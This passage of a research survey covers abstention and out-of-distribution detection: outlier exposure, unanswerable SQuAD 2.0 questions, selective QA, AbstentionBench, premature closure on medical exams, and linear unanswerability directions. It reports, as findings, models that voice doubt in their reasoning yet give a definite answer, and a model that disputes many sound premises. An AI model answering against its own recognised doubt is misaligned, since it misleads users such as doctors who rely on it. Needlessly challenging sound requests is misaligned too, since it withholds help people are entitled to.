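Hendrycks and colleagues reported hardly any loss of accuracy, but they measured it on ordinary test images. They also mostly used outliers only in a short fine-tuning stage, whereas the networks in the later experiment trained with outliers for 100 passes through the data, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from outlier exposure in general and how much from this way of applying it.

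Another experiment in the paper trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with an extra class for outliers. The outliers in training were cups and skyscrapers. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, since they are closer to the ordinary classes. The paper concludes that an extra class works only when the outliers in training resemble those in use.

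That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Two kinds of outlier are a very small sample of everything that is neither a keyboard nor a porcupine, and Hendrycks and colleagues got their best results with far more varied collections. The experiment shows that training on a narrow set of outliers makes a model uncertain on only a narrow range of inputs, but it doesn't show that a broad set must have the same limitation.

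The paper's main argument is that training gives a classifier no incentive to learn features it doesn't need to separate its classes. A network trained to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks, for example, does not need the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. In such a network, the internal features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. A detector that used distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537 for dogs, barely better than chance.

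Features that help detect one kind of outlier may not help detect others. The researchers looked for the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet's ordinary classes from a set of other objects. Keeping only the best 32 combinations improved detection of those objects but made the detector worse at finding textures and wildlife photographs. The overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar images shrank only slowly as models got larger.

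This argument applies most directly to detectors trained without outliers. Outlier exposure can lead a network to learn additional features, and the improvement on most of the test datasets suggests that it does. The argument still explains why the gain might stop at MNIST, because training does not require the network to learn features it doesn't need to distinguish its ordinary photographs from its outliers.

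### Unanswerable questions about other texts

Text models can also learn patterns specific to one dataset. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, trained a large BERT model on SQuAD 2.0, in which crowdworkers wrote unanswerable questions to look answerable. They tested it on very simple questions about when or where an event happened, each paired with a one-sentence passage.

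Some of the unanswerable questions had a tempting wrong answer. Given the sentence "John was born in New York", a model might answer "New York" when asked where John married. Other questions, such as when John was born, had no candidate answer. These should be easy because the sentence does not mention a time.

The model did badly on both. The table gives F1 scores, which for unanswerable questions equal the percentage on which the model abstained. It also includes scores for two models that Sulem and colleagues first trained on MNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses.

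| Test questions | SQuAD 2.0 only | MNLI with three labels first | MNLI with two labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 80.96 | 81.92 | 82.60 |
| Events, answerable | 62.39 | 71.68 | 78.13 |
| Events, unanswerable, tempting answer | 20.80 | 46.40 | 26.00 |
| Events, unanswerable, no candidate | 28.46 | 75.61 | 47.15 |

After training on SQuAD 2.0 alone, the model answered more than 70% of the questions for which the sentence contained nothing of the right type. This may be partly because the rules for writing SQuAD 2.0 required a plausible answer in every paragraph, so the model had little practice with cases where there was none. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the model did even worse when there was a tempting answer, as there was in its training.

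It may also have learned patterns specific to the SQuAD 2.0 questions. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites a 2019 analysis by Yatskar, which found those questions generally easy to detect. Many relied on false premises, asked for information missing from the passage, or jumbled names from it.

Training first on MNLI greatly improved performance on unanswerable questions, even though MNLI contains no questions. Its neutral label probably teaches a model to detect when a text leaves something undetermined. When Sulem and colleagues merged that label with entailment, leaving only "contradiction" and "not contradiction", much of the improvement disappeared.

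On SQuAD 2.0, the three versions scored within two points of each other, with the two-label version slightly ahead. A developer who tested only on that dataset would have chosen the two-label version and missed a 28-point difference on the easy event questions. The new test has only about 250 questions of each type, but the gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

### When the question has an answer but the model is likely to be wrong

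Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied a different reason to abstain. Their BERT model was trained on the first version of SQuAD and then also given questions from another source, such as trivia collections or news articles. Every question had an answer, and for most of the other sources the model got between 40% and 50% right. An outlier detector that rejected everything unfamiliar would therefore discard many correct answers.

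Kamath and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a small separate classifier to predict whether the model's answer was right. The classifier used the lengths of the passage and the answer, together with the model's five highest probabilities. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from one outside source. The test mixed SQuAD questions with questions from a second outside source that the classifier had not seen. Kamath and colleagues tried all 20 pairings of five outside sources and measured what share of questions the system could answer while staying 80% accurate.

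| Method | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 48.2% |
| Confidence threshold, with the known source added to the model's training | 51.8% |
| Separate classifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Separate classifier trained on SQuAD and the known source | 56.1% |
| Best possible with the original model | 74.9% |

Training the classifier on questions from one outside source helped with other outside sources, but only modestly. The classifier scored 5.5 points higher than a simple threshold without training on any outside questions, and adding the one source gained another 2.4 points.

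The benefit also depended on how similar the two sources were. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped each other most. None of the other sources helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one place. The classifier relied heavily on passage length, and without it the share of questions answered fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Length varies greatly between datasets, so some of the transfer probably came from recognising the kind of source.

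Training on unanswerable questions barely helped here. When Kamath and colleagues trained the question-answering model on SQuAD 2.0 instead, their measure of the system's errors fell only from 18.47 to 18.38, where lower is better. The separate classifier was also poor at identifying SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. It was correct 54.0% of the time, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response.

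A system that has learned to assign low confidence to unfamiliar inputs will fail to flag SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, because they look familiar even though the passage doesn't contain an answer. Questions from other sources require almost the opposite judgement, since they look unfamiliar but often have an answer that the model can find.

### Many reasons to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets and used it to test 20 language models. Abstention ranged from almost perfect on a dataset of questions that nobody can answer to almost zero on a medical dataset with missing details. A model's score on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

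Larger models were not noticeably better, with average abstention barely changing between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Greater accuracy did not reliably help either. On questions whose answers might have changed since a model's training, the more accurate models abstained less.

To find out where abstention comes from, Kirichenko and colleagues tested published versions of Tülu 3 from successive stages of training. Training on example responses and then on people's preferences raised abstention on most kinds of question, but abstention fell on questions with missing context, especially after the first of these stages. They suggest that the example responses covered few questions of this kind. If so, learning to abstain on false premises or unanswered scientific questions did not teach the model to abstain when a fact was missing.

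The next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics, reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary versions that the developers had started from. Abstention was 24% lower on average after reasoning training, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that the training had covered. The researchers had made these questions unanswerable by removing all the context before the final question.

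They also varied how many tokens (word fragments) a reasoning model could use before answering. As the limit rose from 512 to 4,096, accuracy improved, while abstention stayed about the same on one dataset and fell on another. The model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning but then gave a definite answer, much as Liu and colleagues found. Describing the situations that call for abstention in the model's instructions helped considerably, with little loss of precision.

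These results come from models of the GPT-4o and o1 generation. OpenAI's later GPT-5 reasoning model did only somewhat better than o3 on the same benchmark. But recent models can be excellent at one familiar form of abstention, as Claude Opus 4.6 was when Sekharan and colleagues tested it on SQuAD 2.0.

Models do much worse when the missing part is an option in a list. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (May 2026), Handler, Bedi and Shah deleted the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical exam questions. Five leading models still picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest, according to *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), an article about this and related studies. On 490 questions from another medical collection, the range was 53% to 82%.

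Such a question still has a correct answer, which a doctor could give without seeing the options, but the list omits it. The model is like an image classifier that has to call a horse either a cat or a dog. Because an exam normally implies that one option is right, some of these responses may reflect the format more than a failure to detect the problem, though the reason would matter little to a patient or doctor who relied on the answer. Instructions that emphasised safety greatly reduced the average rate of wrong answers, from about 70% to 48%, but that is still nearly half of the questions.

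The article describes a similar gap in a study of ambiguous requests by Su and Cardie (2026). When the researchers asked ten models directly whether a request was ambiguous, the models often identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. In normal use, even the models that asked for clarification the most did so only about 5% of the time.

Telling a model to look for problems can also produce false alarms. The article describes a pilot experiment by Wagner in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, told to check premises, disputed 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound ones. If a model abstains more often on a new kind of question, that is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the researchers also test similar questions that have an answer.

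### A shared signal inside the model

A model's internal activity may separate answerable from unanswerable questions more consistently than its responses do. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a pattern of activity that marks questions whose passage lacks the answer. They averaged the activity for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones:

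v = mean of h over unanswerable questions − mean of h over answerable questions

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at one layer and one position in the text. The difference v contains as many numbers as h and can be treated as a direction in the space of possible activity. Each layer and position gives its own v, so Lavi and colleagues had to choose among many.

To choose a direction, they added each candidate to the model's activity while it processed some validation questions, then kept the one that most increased the model's likelihood of beginning its response with "unanswerable". To score a new question, they calculated how far the model's activity extended along that direction, h · v/|v|, and flagged the question if the score exceeded a threshold.

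Lavi and colleagues found directions in two models using four datasets, then tested each direction on all four. Two of the datasets, SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA, include questions unanswerable from the start. In the versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue that they used, researchers had replaced the right paragraph with a similar one that lacked the answer. For comparison, Lavi and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier on the same kind of activity.

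On the dataset used for fitting, the classifier caught about 87% of unanswerable questions, compared with 83% for the direction. On other datasets, the classifier's rate fell by an average of 30.2 points and the direction's by only 7.4. A classifier adjusts its weights to anything that separates its training examples, including accidental differences between the two sets of questions. The direction is less likely to pick up these differences because it is much simpler, just the difference between two averages, and because Lavi and colleagues also selected it for its effect on abstention.

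Those figures overstate the transfer because they count only unanswerable questions. The next table gives F1 scores for Llama-3-8B that weigh answerable and unanswerable questions equally. The recalibrated version uses the same direction with an adjusted threshold.

| Fitted on | Method | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Classifier | 83.6 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 53.8 |
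| SQuAD 2.0 | Direction | 82.7 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 48.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Direction, recalibrated | 82.7 | 91.5 | 77.4 | 77.0 |
| MuSiQue | Classifier | 44.3 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 83.0 |
| MuSiQue | Direction | 51.0 | 65.0 | 57.3 | 77.1 |
| MuSiQue | Direction, recalibrated | 82.5 | 90.8 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

The direction from SQuAD 2.0 caught 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, but its F1 score there was only 48.6. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, that score means it also flagged about five in six of the answerable ones as unanswerable. The direction from MuSiQue caught only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

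A new threshold corrected both errors. With it, the direction from MuSiQue scored 82.5 on SQuAD 2.0, almost the same as the direction found on SQuAD 2.0 itself. The direction evidently already ranked the new questions well, and only the threshold was wrong. But choosing a new threshold presumably requires some examples of the new kind of question, which a developer who knows nothing about the bad inputs to come does not have.

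Adding enough of the direction to the model's activations made the model abstain in 96% of cases, while removing it led the model to answer even when the passage was insufficient. The direction is therefore less likely to be merely tracking an incidental feature of the datasets.

All four datasets pair a question with a passage, so they are fairly similar, and transfer between them is a limited test. Lavi and colleagues also tried the directions on SelfAware and CREPE, which include questions that lack an answer for other reasons, for example because scientists disagree or the answer depends on personal opinion. They report that the directions also transferred to these datasets, much as caution learned on mathematics transferred in Arora and colleagues' experiments.
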